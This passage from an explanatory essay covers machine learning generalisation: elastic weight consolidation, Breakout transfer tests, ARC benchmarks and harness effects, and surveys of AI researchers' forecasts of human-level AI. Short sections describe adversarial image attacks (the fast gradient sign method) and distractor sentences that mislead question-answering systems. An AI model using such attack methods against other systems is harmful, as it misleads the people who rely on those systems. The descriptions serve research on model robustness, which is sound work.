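L_B is the ordinary error on task B, θᵢ is the i-th weight, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of training on A. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Each penalty works like a spring with stiffness Fᵢ that pulls a weight back towards its old value. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's outputs on task A depend on that weight. Near the best setting for A, Fᵢ equals the second derivative of the error, so it shows how steeply the error on A rises when the weight moves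 away.

The penalty has a justification in probability theory. By Bayes' rule, for data from the two tasks,

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is the error on B with its sign reversed, and the last does not depend on the weights. The middle term contains all the relevant information about A. Nobody can compute that term exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a bell curve centred on the old weights, narrow for weights with a large Fᵢ and wide for the others. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, which gives the penalty.

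A made-up network with two weights shows the effect. Suppose that training on A ended with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and that A depends heavily on the first weight (F₁ = 10) but hardly at all on the second (F₂ = 0.1). Task B only requires the weights to add up to 4, so its error is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 4)². With λ = 1, elastic weight consolidation minimises

½(w₁ + w₂ − 4)² + ½ · 10 · (w₁ − 1)² + ½ · 0.1 · (w₂ − 1)²

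At the minimum both derivatives are zero, which gives

10(w₁ − 1) = 0.1(w₂ − 1) = 4 − w₁ − w₂

The second weight therefore moves 100 times as far as the first, giving w₁ ≈ 1.02 and w₂ ≈ 2.80. Ordinary training would move both weights equally, to 2. A third option is two springs of the same stiffness, here the average of 10 and 0.1.

| Method | w₁ | w₂ | Increase in error on A | Error on B (2 at the start) |
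|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal springs (5.05 each) | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Without a penalty on changing its weights, the network learns task B but forgets task A. An equal penalty on changing every weight protects A fairly well but prevents the network from learning B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. They made a series of tasks from the MNIST digits, each of which applied its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. Earlier methods had worked on at most two such tasks. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned a long series of them, and its error rate rose only slightly. When two shuffles were very different, the network used mostly separate weights in its early layers but still shared those near the output, where the labels were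 the same.

The Atari experiment was harder. The team drew sets of ten games from 19 that the ordinary network could learn to play at human level. A single network played the ten games in random order, returning to each several times. It earned up to 1 point per game, with the full point for playing at human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Its total stayed below 1 with ordinary training. Adding the penalty allowed it to learn several games, although it did not match ten separate networks.

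The agent also had help from a network about four times the usual size, a separate short-term memory for each game, and a few weights reserved for each game. The penalty applied to a game only after 20 million frames, or roughly 93 hours of play. To find out why performance fell short, the researchers added noise to weights that were irrelevant according to the Fisher information. The score dropped, so the method was wrongly treating some important weights as free to change.

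The experiment measured whether a network kept its old skills, but not whether those skills made the next game easier to learn, and a general learner would need both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the method on altered digits in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that it greatly reduces forgetting and found that it makes new tasks slightly slower to learn. They still call forgetting the main obstacle to learning tasks in sequence. Developers of large language models mostly avoid it by training on an enormous mixture of material at once.

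### Small changes to familiar tasks

Kansky and colleagues, at the company Vicarious, ran something close to the test that Lake and colleagues had imagined. In *Schema Networks* (2017), they trained a deep reinforcement learning network on Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They then tested it, without further training, on altered versions of the game, such as one with the paddle slightly higher and one with an unbreakable wall in the middle. The network's scores fell steeply. The researchers' own program, which learned rules about objects such as "a brick disappears when the ball hits it", kept most of its score. But this program received a list of the objects and their positions, so it never had to find them in the pixels.

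The network had apparently learned which move to make for each picture without learning what the paddle is for. This was strong evidence that a superhuman Breakout score did not imply an understanding of Breakout. It was weaker evidence about what such networks could learn, because this network's training had never shown the paddle anywhere else. More varied training might have helped, as it had helped KataGo to play on boards of different sizes.

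Adversarial images involve much smaller changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described a quick way to make them. Take a photograph x with the correct label y, find how the network's error J would change with each input number, and move every number a tiny distance ε in the direction that increases the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂J(x, y)/∂x)

In the best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence, then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence after a change that people can't see. They explained that many small changes to the input add up. A unit in the network multiplies each input by a weight wᵢ and sums the results. If each of n inputs shifts by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by ε · Σ|wᵢ|, which grows with n. If a photograph has 150,000 inputs and the weights have an average size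 of 0.01, shifting each input by 0.007 raises the sum by 10.5.

Adversarial images show that a network's categories differ from human ones, even when the network and people agree on almost every ordinary photograph. An attacker has to choose the change deliberately, and random noise of the same size rarely causes errors, so these images don't show that the network will fail on ordinary photographs it hasn't seen. Training on adversarial images makes networks more resistant, but no defence has removed the problem.

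Jia and Liang (2017) made similar changes to a reading test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a program reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and picks out the words that answer a question. They added a sentence to the paragraph that resembled the question but was about something else. For a question about a quarterback in a particular Super Bowl, they added a line about an invented quarterback called Jeff Dean in the "Champ Bowl", and a program that had answered correctly now answered "Jeff Dean". Across 16 published systems, the average score fell from 75 to 36 percent. People's scores fell much less.

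The systems had evidently relied on matching words. When the researchers retrained one on paragraphs with added sentences, it recovered most of its score. Its score fell again when they put the added sentence at the start instead of the end and used different invented names, so it had learned to ignore only one kind of distraction. Large language models still had some of this weakness in 2023, when Shi and colleagues found that irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems lowered the models' scores.

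Zhang and colleagues (2016) changed the training data instead of the test. They replaced the labels on 50,000 small photographs with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Because the labels no longer had any relation to the pictures, a network could only memorise them. Standard networks memorised every label, but did no better than chance on new photographs. The same networks, trained the same way, generalise well when the labels are correct.

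Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks have enough capacity to memorise their training examples, so a perfect score on those examples does not show that a network will succeed on new ones. Many researchers had assumed that networks generalise because they lack this capacity. The result removed a theoretical reason to expect success outside the training data, so researchers had to test for it case by case. It did not show that networks merely memorise real photographs, since a network that did so would fail on new ones.

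### Learning from a few examples in a prompt

Language models later let researchers study how quickly a network learns a new task after extensive earlier training. GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020, was trained only to predict the next piece of text, using hundreds of billions of words. The researchers gave it new tasks by putting a few solved examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. GPT-3 got about 34 percent of three-digit additions right with no examples and about 80 percent with examples.

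This supported the reviewer who had told Lake and colleagues that people and the Atari network were solving different tasks. After broad training, a network could perform many tasks from a handful of examples, without the object-based rules or drawing instructions that other researchers had built in. But it was often unclear how much the network learned from the examples. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones barely lowered scores on many classification tasks. In those cases, the model mainly used the examples to select among skills it already had.

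### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had objected in 2019 to judging intelligence by skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he argued that a developer with unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge can produce any level of skill at a given task, so skill alone says little about the system that acquired it. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. In outline, its efficiency on one task is

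difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is an average of this over all the tasks in the range. By this measure, learning Frostbite in 15 minutes is worth far more than learning it in 924 hours. The definition also deals with the complaint that people start with an advantage, because their prior knowledge counts against them. The trouble is that nobody can measure a lifetime of experience and a set of training data in the same units.

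Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to limit differences in prior knowledge between solvers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but is harder for machines, although people without special training can solve every task. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24 percent.

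By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on the first version and 90.4 percent on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Contest entries also caught up in the results released on 4 December 2026. The mathematician-led project Fields Model won with 91.25 percent, and four teams passed the 85 percent required for the main prize. The winners' system ran without internet access, according to their press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

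The third version, released in March 2026, is closer to the Frostbite comparison. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, a program earns

(human actions ÷ program's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A program that needs twice as many actions as that player gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. A score of 60 percent therefore does not mean that a program solved 60 percent of the games. The measure counts only actions in the game, not the computation behind them, and it leaves out everything a model learned beforehand. In Chollet's terms it covers only part of the experience in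 the denominator.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, returns its move and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, uses two harnesses. Under its Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. Under the Provider Adapter harness, the hidden reasoning from earlier moves stays available, and the provider's software condenses the record when it grows too long.

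ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best scores at any reasoning setting were 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the second harness. At maximum reasoning effort, it scored 62.7 and 98.6 percent. At medium effort, its score fell to 38.6 percent with the Standard harness but was still 98.4 percent with the second, so the need to reconstruct its earlier thinking seems to have accounted for much of Astra's difficulty.

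| Model (2026) | Standard harness, % | With reasoning kept, % | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March) | 0.37 | – | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8 | 38.3 (OpenAI's own run) | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2 | – | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8 | 97.5 | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3 | 100 | Faisal |
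| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2 | – | Faisal |

The GPT-5.6 figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a report on a small technology news site, and are less reliable than ARC Prize's own.

The case for the Standard harness is that it tests every provider's model under the same conditions. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes further and credits Astra's higher score to the software, which is only partly right. Chollet rules out harnesses made for this benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the tester reports them along with the cost. The adapter is a general setting of this kind and contains no knowledge about the games. People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so discarding a model's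 reasoning is a strange way to compare it with them.

In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game for which researchers had built a harness, or special software, and 0 percent on an unfamiliar game. The Atari networks had also failed to carry skill from one game to another, but in this test the specialised part came from human effort.

Astra did well on games it had not seen, and ARC Prize says it used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96 percent of the levels. It wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and made up a shorthand for keeping track of the state. This looks much more like the flexible learning that Lake and colleagues had found missing than anything the systems of 2016 did.

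It is less clear how much of the improvement came from practice on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and it has not explained the jump in the model's score. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on data from the same genre, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. This matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence, because more practice can raise a model's score without making it a more efficient learner.

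## What surveyed researchers said about dates and distance

Experiments on transfer showed what the systems of 2016 lacked, but estimates of how long it would take to supply it usually came from surveys of AI researchers. Pollsters ran at least four such surveys between late 2012 and early 2017. In three of them, respondents typically gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by a date between 2040 and 2065, but small changes in the question moved the answers by decades. Researchers' estimates of how much of the distance their own area had covered implied that the rest would take anything from a few decades to several centuries.

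### Four surveys

Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups: attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford in 2012, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, doubted that their sample was typical. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question on his behalf to its fellows, whom it elects for long and significant contributions. The question and answers appear in *Etzioni 2016 survey* from AI Impacts, the research group of Grace and Salvatier, who led the 2016 researcher survey. Early the next year, Walsh (2017) polled members of the public and authors from AI and robotics conferences for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*.

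| Survey | Researchers asked | When | Replies | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Participants in AI philosophy and AGI conferences, Greek AI researchers, the 100 most cited authors | November 2012 to May 2013 | 170 of 549 (31%) | The year with "a (10% / 50% / 90%) probability for such HLMI to exist", or never | Medians 2022, 2040 and 2075 |
| Etzioni | AAAI fellows | March 2016 | 80 of 193 (41%) | "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" | Next 10 years 0%, 10–25 years 7.5%, over 25 years 67.5%, never 25% |
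| Grace and colleagues | Authors at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences | May and June 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | "How many years until you expect" a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, or how likely HLMI is in 10, 20 and 40 years | Combined curve: 10% within 9 years, 50% within 45 |
| Walsh | AI authors; robotics authors and fellows | January and February 2017 | 200 and 101, no response rate given | The date with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, from a list running from 2025 to "after 2100" and "never" | Medians for 50%: 2061 (AI) and 2065 (robotics) |

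Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions, while Grace and colleagues' stricter one covers every task.

Researchers' predicted dates moved later while deep learning was taking off. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the survey's results, gives a plain median of 2057 for an even chance of HLMI, whereas earlier surveys had given medians between 2035 and 2050. AI Impacts attributes this partly to the stricter definition. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Walsh used the easier definition and got even later dates. The pollsters had also surveyed different kinds of people.

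### Who replied

Of the 170 replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 came from people at the AGI conferences. The median for that group was 2040, the same as for the whole sample, while the other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. Walsh objected that people who choose to work on general intelligence are likely to expect it early. The AGI conference group also had the highest response rate, at 65 percent, compared with 29 percent for the most cited authors. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) found a similar difference in 2018 between people at a conference on human-level AI and people at two mainstream conferences.

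Respondents to an older poll were more sceptical. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to figures Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers, 41 percent of the 123 votes were for more than 50 years and another 41 percent for never. The wording was more demanding and the audience was different, so the contrast may not mean that researchers changed their minds between 2006 and 2012.

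People who thought the question foolish may not have answered. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". They then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two gave earlier dates than was typical for their group, and one gave a later date. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that the majority who had not replied expected HLMI later, but three answers are too few to rule it out, and the most sceptical people were perhaps the most likely to ignore a second request.

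They also left "never" answers out of their medians. Only 7 respondents said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50 percent, so counting those answers as very late dates would hardly change the median of 2040. But 28 said that it would never reach 90 percent. Counting these the same way would move the 90 percent median from 2075 to a year later than about 60 percent of the dated answers.

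To avoid attracting people with strong views, Grace and colleagues left the subject out of their invitation, kept the survey to about 12 minutes, and paid respondents. They then looked up the public profiles of respondents and of a random sample of people who had not replied. They describe the differences between the two groups as small, but some are not negligible. Respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years since starting their doctorates, against 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for the others. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. They probably had little effect on the dates given for HLMI, since neither citations nor seniority predicted a respondent's date, but they matter more for the question about subfields.

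Grace and colleagues surveyed only machine learning conference authors, who are one part of the AI field. They were reassured that Walsh's broader sample gave 2061, close to their own 2057, in answer to a question they described as almost identical to theirs. But Walsh had used the easier definition, so the two groups gave nearly the same date for different achievements. The machine learning authors may have been more optimistic, or perhaps neither group paid much attention to the definition.

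### The dispute over Etzioni's poll

Etzioni published his results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline denying that experts considered superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". In his interpretation, the 67.5 percent who chose "more than 25 years" and the 25 percent who chose "never" all thought superintelligence was too remote to worry about.

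One of the 67.5 percent was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had been warning about the risks of advanced AI. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and co-author of the 2016 researcher survey, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the highly cited authors who answered them saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell gave climate change as an example of something a person can expect to be both distant and dangerous.

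Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed about timing. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for human-level AI to become 50 percent likely, so a majority would naturally expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years too. Bostrom's book did not depend on early dates either. He had written that the medians in the expert surveys gave too little weight to late arrival. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

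Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work but maintained that his article had contributed new data.

Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument about timing. "More than 25 years" covers both 26 years and 500, and the question mentions no probability, so a fellow who saw a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have had to choose that answer. The poll does support the narrower conclusion that none of 80 senior researchers expected superintelligence within ten years. Another 25 percent answered "never", which suggests that outright doubt was more common among established researchers than Müller and Bostrom's results imply, although superintelligence is a much higher bar than HLMI.

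### From three answers to one curve

The 2016 survey's figure of 45 years comes from three estimates by each respondent, each pairing a number of years with a probability of HLMI, and not from an average of dates that people gave. Half the respondents received what Grace and colleagues call the fixed-probability wording and said how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. The other half received the fixed-year wording and gave the probability of HLMI in 10, 20 and 40 years. The 40 was a typing error for 50, and AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* preserves the question as respondents saw it.

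The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and rise towards 100 percent. One parameter controls the shape of the curve and the other stretches it in time. If a person gave the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the fitted curve F is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

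(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

Finally, they averaged the heights of all N curves at every date:

combined F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The combined curve reaches 50 percent after 45 years. To see what this kind of average does, suppose that three hypothetical researchers each have the simplest gamma curve, F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years until that researcher's curve reaches 50 percent.

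| | Years until 50% | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 41.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 15 | 37% | 85% |
| Researcher B | 40 | 16% | 51% |
| Researcher C | 200 | 3% | 13% |
| Combined curve | 41.5 | 19% | 50% |

The combined date is close to B's. Averaging the three dates instead would give 85 years, because C's answer would dominate. In the near future, though, the combined curve depends mostly on A, the most optimistic of the three, who accounts for two thirds of the 19 percent.

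The survey's combined curve gives a 10 percent chance of HLMI within nine years, but a minority of respondents with very early dates produced most of that figure. When asked when HLMI would be 10 percent likely, respondents gave a median answer of 15 years, and when asked how likely it was within ten years, they gave a median of 1 percent. These medians contradict the blog Slate Star Codex, which took the survey to mean that half of the experts saw at least a 10 percent chance within ten years.

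The method also cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come, since every gamma curve eventually approaches 100 percent. For distant events, it has to extrapolate far beyond the dates on the form. Respondents who gave probabilities for the full automation of labour had a median of 3 percent for 50 years ahead, the latest date on the form. Anything the combined curve implies about when these respondents would reach 50 percent therefore comes from the shape of the curves fitted to their answers, not from the answers themselves.

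### How the wording changed the dates

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to answer either the question about HLMI or the one about full automation. The second group first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated and estimated when that would happen. Finally, they estimated when all labour would be automated. In the combined forecast, full automation had a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 50 percent chance within 122 years, compared with 9 and 45 years for HLMI.

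Full automation can come before HLMI or together with it, but not 77 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. The researchers were randomly assigned their questions, so the gap must come from the questions.

The plain medians from AI Impacts show where answers to the two question wordings agreed and where they differed. The middle column is for people given the fixed-probability wording, and the right-hand column is for people given the fixed-year wording.

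| Machines can replace or do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance by a fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 10 | 50% in 10 years |
| Retail salespeople | 13.5 | 30% in 10 years, 60% in 20 |
| Surgeons | 30 | 20% in 20 years, 50% in 50 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 10% in 20 years, 30% in 40 |
| AI researchers | 50 | 10% in 50 years |
| All occupations (full automation) | 90 | 0.01% in 20 years, 3% in 50 |

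The two wordings produced the same forecast for truck drivers and nearly the same one for shop staff. When the job was AI researcher, one group gave automation within 50 years a 50 percent chance, while the other gave it 10 percent. The fixed-year wording generally produced later forecasts, and it made the most difference for remote and abstract questions. Under that wording, the median chance within 20 years was 10 percent for HLMI and 0.01 percent for full automation.

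The table contains another contradiction. AI research is a task, so machines cannot do every task before they can do AI research, but the median date for HLMI is ten years earlier than the date for AI research. Slate Star Codex suggested that researchers thought their own job was hard to automate because they knew it in detail, while writing a bestseller looked easy because they knew less about it. The same idea could explain the gap between HLMI and full automation. A person can put a date on "every task" without thinking of any particular task, whereas someone who has just named the hardest job she can think of has a definite obstacle in mind.

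The later dates may be better because respondents had thought harder before giving them. But choosing the last occupation to be automated may also have fixed their attention on an unusual case. Some may have thought of jobs in which customers want a human being, or of how slowly firms change, although they had been told to ignore both. The survey data cannot show which of these effects was larger.

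Walsh's respondents classified up to 70 occupations as safe or at risk before they reached his question about HLMI. If thinking about particular jobs leads people to predict later dates, this may help explain why he got later dates than Müller and Bostrom did with the same definition.

### Asia and North America

Where respondents had studied affected their forecasts even more than whether they gave dates or probabilities. The combined forecast of those with a first degree from an Asian university put a 50 percent chance on HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with a North American degree. The figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States, the two largest countries in the sample. Many of the respondents who had studied in Asia were already working elsewhere.

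Grace and colleagues used a regression to check whether other differences between the groups could explain this. After adjusting for gender, seniority, citation count and question wording, researchers with North American degrees still gave dates 2.9 times as far away as those with Asian degrees, and researchers with European degrees gave dates 1.7 times as far away. By comparison, the fixed-probability wording brought the dates about 29 percent closer.

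People at the same conferences read much the same papers, so it is hard to attribute a 44-year gap to differences in technical knowledge. The two groups gave similar estimates for truck drivers (10.2 and 10.6 years) but not for retail staff (10.0 and 20.2 years). General attitudes to technology, or different ideas of what retail staff do, may have influenced the answers, but the survey had no questions about either.

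### What the dates were worth

Grace and colleagues acknowledged that expert forecasts of AI might be unreliable. A long-term study of political forecasting had found experts less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation, and scientific breakthroughs look even harder to predict than politics. Grace and colleagues defended their survey by arguing that progress in many technologies is surprisingly regular over long periods, so experts could use past trends, and that the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a random individual's.

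The first argument requires respondents to have used such trends, but a third of them said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive. Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel, but if a question pushes everyone's answer in the same direction, adding more respondents won't remove that error. Grace and colleagues averaged the fixed-year and fixed-probability results because research on forecasting gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate. This is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't ensure that the middle figure is correct.

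According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson, an economist, thinks nobody should believe AI researchers who give 50-year timescales, because their answers change when the question changes and because people are overconfident about things that are abstract and far away.

Individual answers also differed widely. Slate Star Codex noted that several respondents were practically certain of HLMI by 2035, while others put the chance at 20 percent or less by 2100. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher, more than half of those who answered said "not much", so many of them did not know how divided their field was.

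A particular year such as 2061 therefore had little support. But whichever question they got, typical respondents gave HLMI or full automation at most a small chance of arriving within ten years. Researchers also did not agree that HLMI was centuries away, even though existing systems were narrow. The forecasts for single tasks deserve more trust than those for HLMI because researchers knew these tasks better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later checked the task forecasts and found that equal numbers were too early and too late.

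### How much of the distance each subfield had covered

Hanson preferred to ask researchers about something they had seen for themselves. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he went back to a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, his old speciality. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that this area had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, without speeding up noticeably. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Until 2017 he put the same question to experts he happened to meet, and added their answers to his post. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) tabulates them. Some examples are:

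| Year | Researcher | Area | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level at the start | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
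| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years |

If an area has covered a fraction f of the distance in t years and continues at the same average rate, the whole distance takes t/f years, and the time remaining is

t/f − t

At a constant rate, covering 5 percent of the distance to human-level AI (HLAI) in 20 years implies another 380 years, and covering 10 percent implies another 180. Hanson concluded that HLAI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the formula to his whole list and gets a median of 372 years from 2020.

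Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents a similar question. Each respondent named the area they had worked in longest, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated what fraction of the distance to roughly human-level ability it had covered since they started. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, excluding those that said the area had already reached that level. The median answer implied that the area would reach it 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the time implied by Hanson's poll.

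Much of the difference comes from experience. Hanson asked about the last twenty years, so he mostly questioned people who had been in the field that long. Only eight of the 107 had been in their area for twenty years or more, and their answers implied a median of 142 years. The answers of the 69 people with less than ten years' experience implied a median of 24 years. The authors who replied to the survey were newer to the field than those who ignored it, so a more representative sample would probably have implied a longer wait.

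Veterans and newcomers can disagree in this way even if both are right about the past. Suppose between 1996 and 2016 an area covered 20 percent of the distance, and half of this progress came in the last five years. A researcher who started in 1996 has seen 20 percent covered in 20 years and, at that rate, should expect the rest to take 80 more. One who started in 2011, with 90 percent still to go, has seen a ninth of that covered in five years and should expect the rest to take 40 more. Newcomers may also overrate the advances they have witnessed. AI Impacts mentions both explanations, and the survey cannot distinguish between them.

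The extrapolation depends heavily on whether progress is speeding up. Take an area that has covered 20 percent of the distance in 10 years, with the second five years going twice as fast as the first. The first half then contributed 6.7 percentage points and the second 13.3, or 2.67 points a year. There are three simple ways to continue:

| Assumption about the future | Years to cover the other 80% |
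|---|---|
| The average rate of the last 10 years | 40 |
| The rate of the last 5 years | 30 |
| The rate goes on doubling every 5 years | 10 |

In the last case, the next five years contribute 26.7 points and the following five contribute 53.3, for a total of 80. The same estimate of past progress is compatible with a wait of 10 years or 40.

Most respondents saw progress accelerate. Grace and colleagues report that 67 percent found progress faster in the second half of their careers and 10 percent in the first half. They present this as a view about machine learning as a whole, but the questionnaire asked about the respondent's own area. The median career was six years, so the second half was typically the three years before the survey, when deep learning was spreading quickly. Hanson received similar answers. Nobody on his list who answered before 2014 reported faster progress, and those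 who reported it in 2015 and 2016 dated it to the last few years.

The median answer about subfields corresponds to 2056, the same year as the median answer to the direct question about HLMI with the fixed-probability wording. AI Impacts points out the match, but it is weak confirmation because the calculation assumes a constant rate of progress. Two thirds of respondents thought that assumption was wrong, and the calculation would have given an earlier date if it had assumed that the acceleration would last.

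A more basic problem with saying that a field has covered some percentage of the distance is that progress has no natural unit. Savings that grow at a steady percentage rate from 1,000 to 1,000,000 dollars pass 31,600 dollars after half the time. Measured in dollars, they have covered only 3 percent of the distance, and the formula would predict a remaining wait more than thirty times too long. If ability in some area grows in a similar way, a field that a veteran puts at 5 percent may be much closer to the end than that figure suggests. But nobody knew which units to measure ability in, and with other units the formula could predict too short a wait.

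Hanson asked people to judge their field as researchers had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because he thought they might otherwise define it in hindsight by the problems that had turned out to be solvable. The 2016 questionnaire contained no such instruction. Its respondents had published at machine learning conferences, which included little work on analogical reasoning or knowledge representation, two of the slow areas on Hanson's list.

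AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. Half of the subfields would still be below human level then, and a machine with a person's full range of abilities would presumably need most of those too. If human-level AI had to wait for robotic grasping, which had covered less than 1 percent of the distance in 20 years, the formula would give almost two thousand years.

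Some necessary subfields might not have existed yet. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, allowing several answers, 48 percent of respondents chose cognitive science, 40 percent chose neural networks, and 33 percent chose methods that nobody yet knew. An estimate based on existing subfields leaves out the time needed to discover such methods. But one new method could also advance many subfields at once, and then their past rates of progress would be a poor guide to future progress.

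### What researchers thought the public got wrong

Grace and colleagues also asked whether people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings, and if so, which mattered most. Of the 118 respondents, 74 described a misunderstanding. Thirteen of them said people underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress, and only two said people overestimated the distance. Another nine answers mentioned underestimating the distance from generality or from open-ended tasks, and ten mentioned overestimating the state of the art in other ways.

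The question was about the misunderstandings behind people's worries, and the natural way to explain a mistaken worry about AI is to say that people think AI is more advanced than it is. The question therefore encouraged that answer, and respondents who thought the public too complacent had less reason to say so. The numbers are also small, and AI Impacts allowed one answer to count in several categories.

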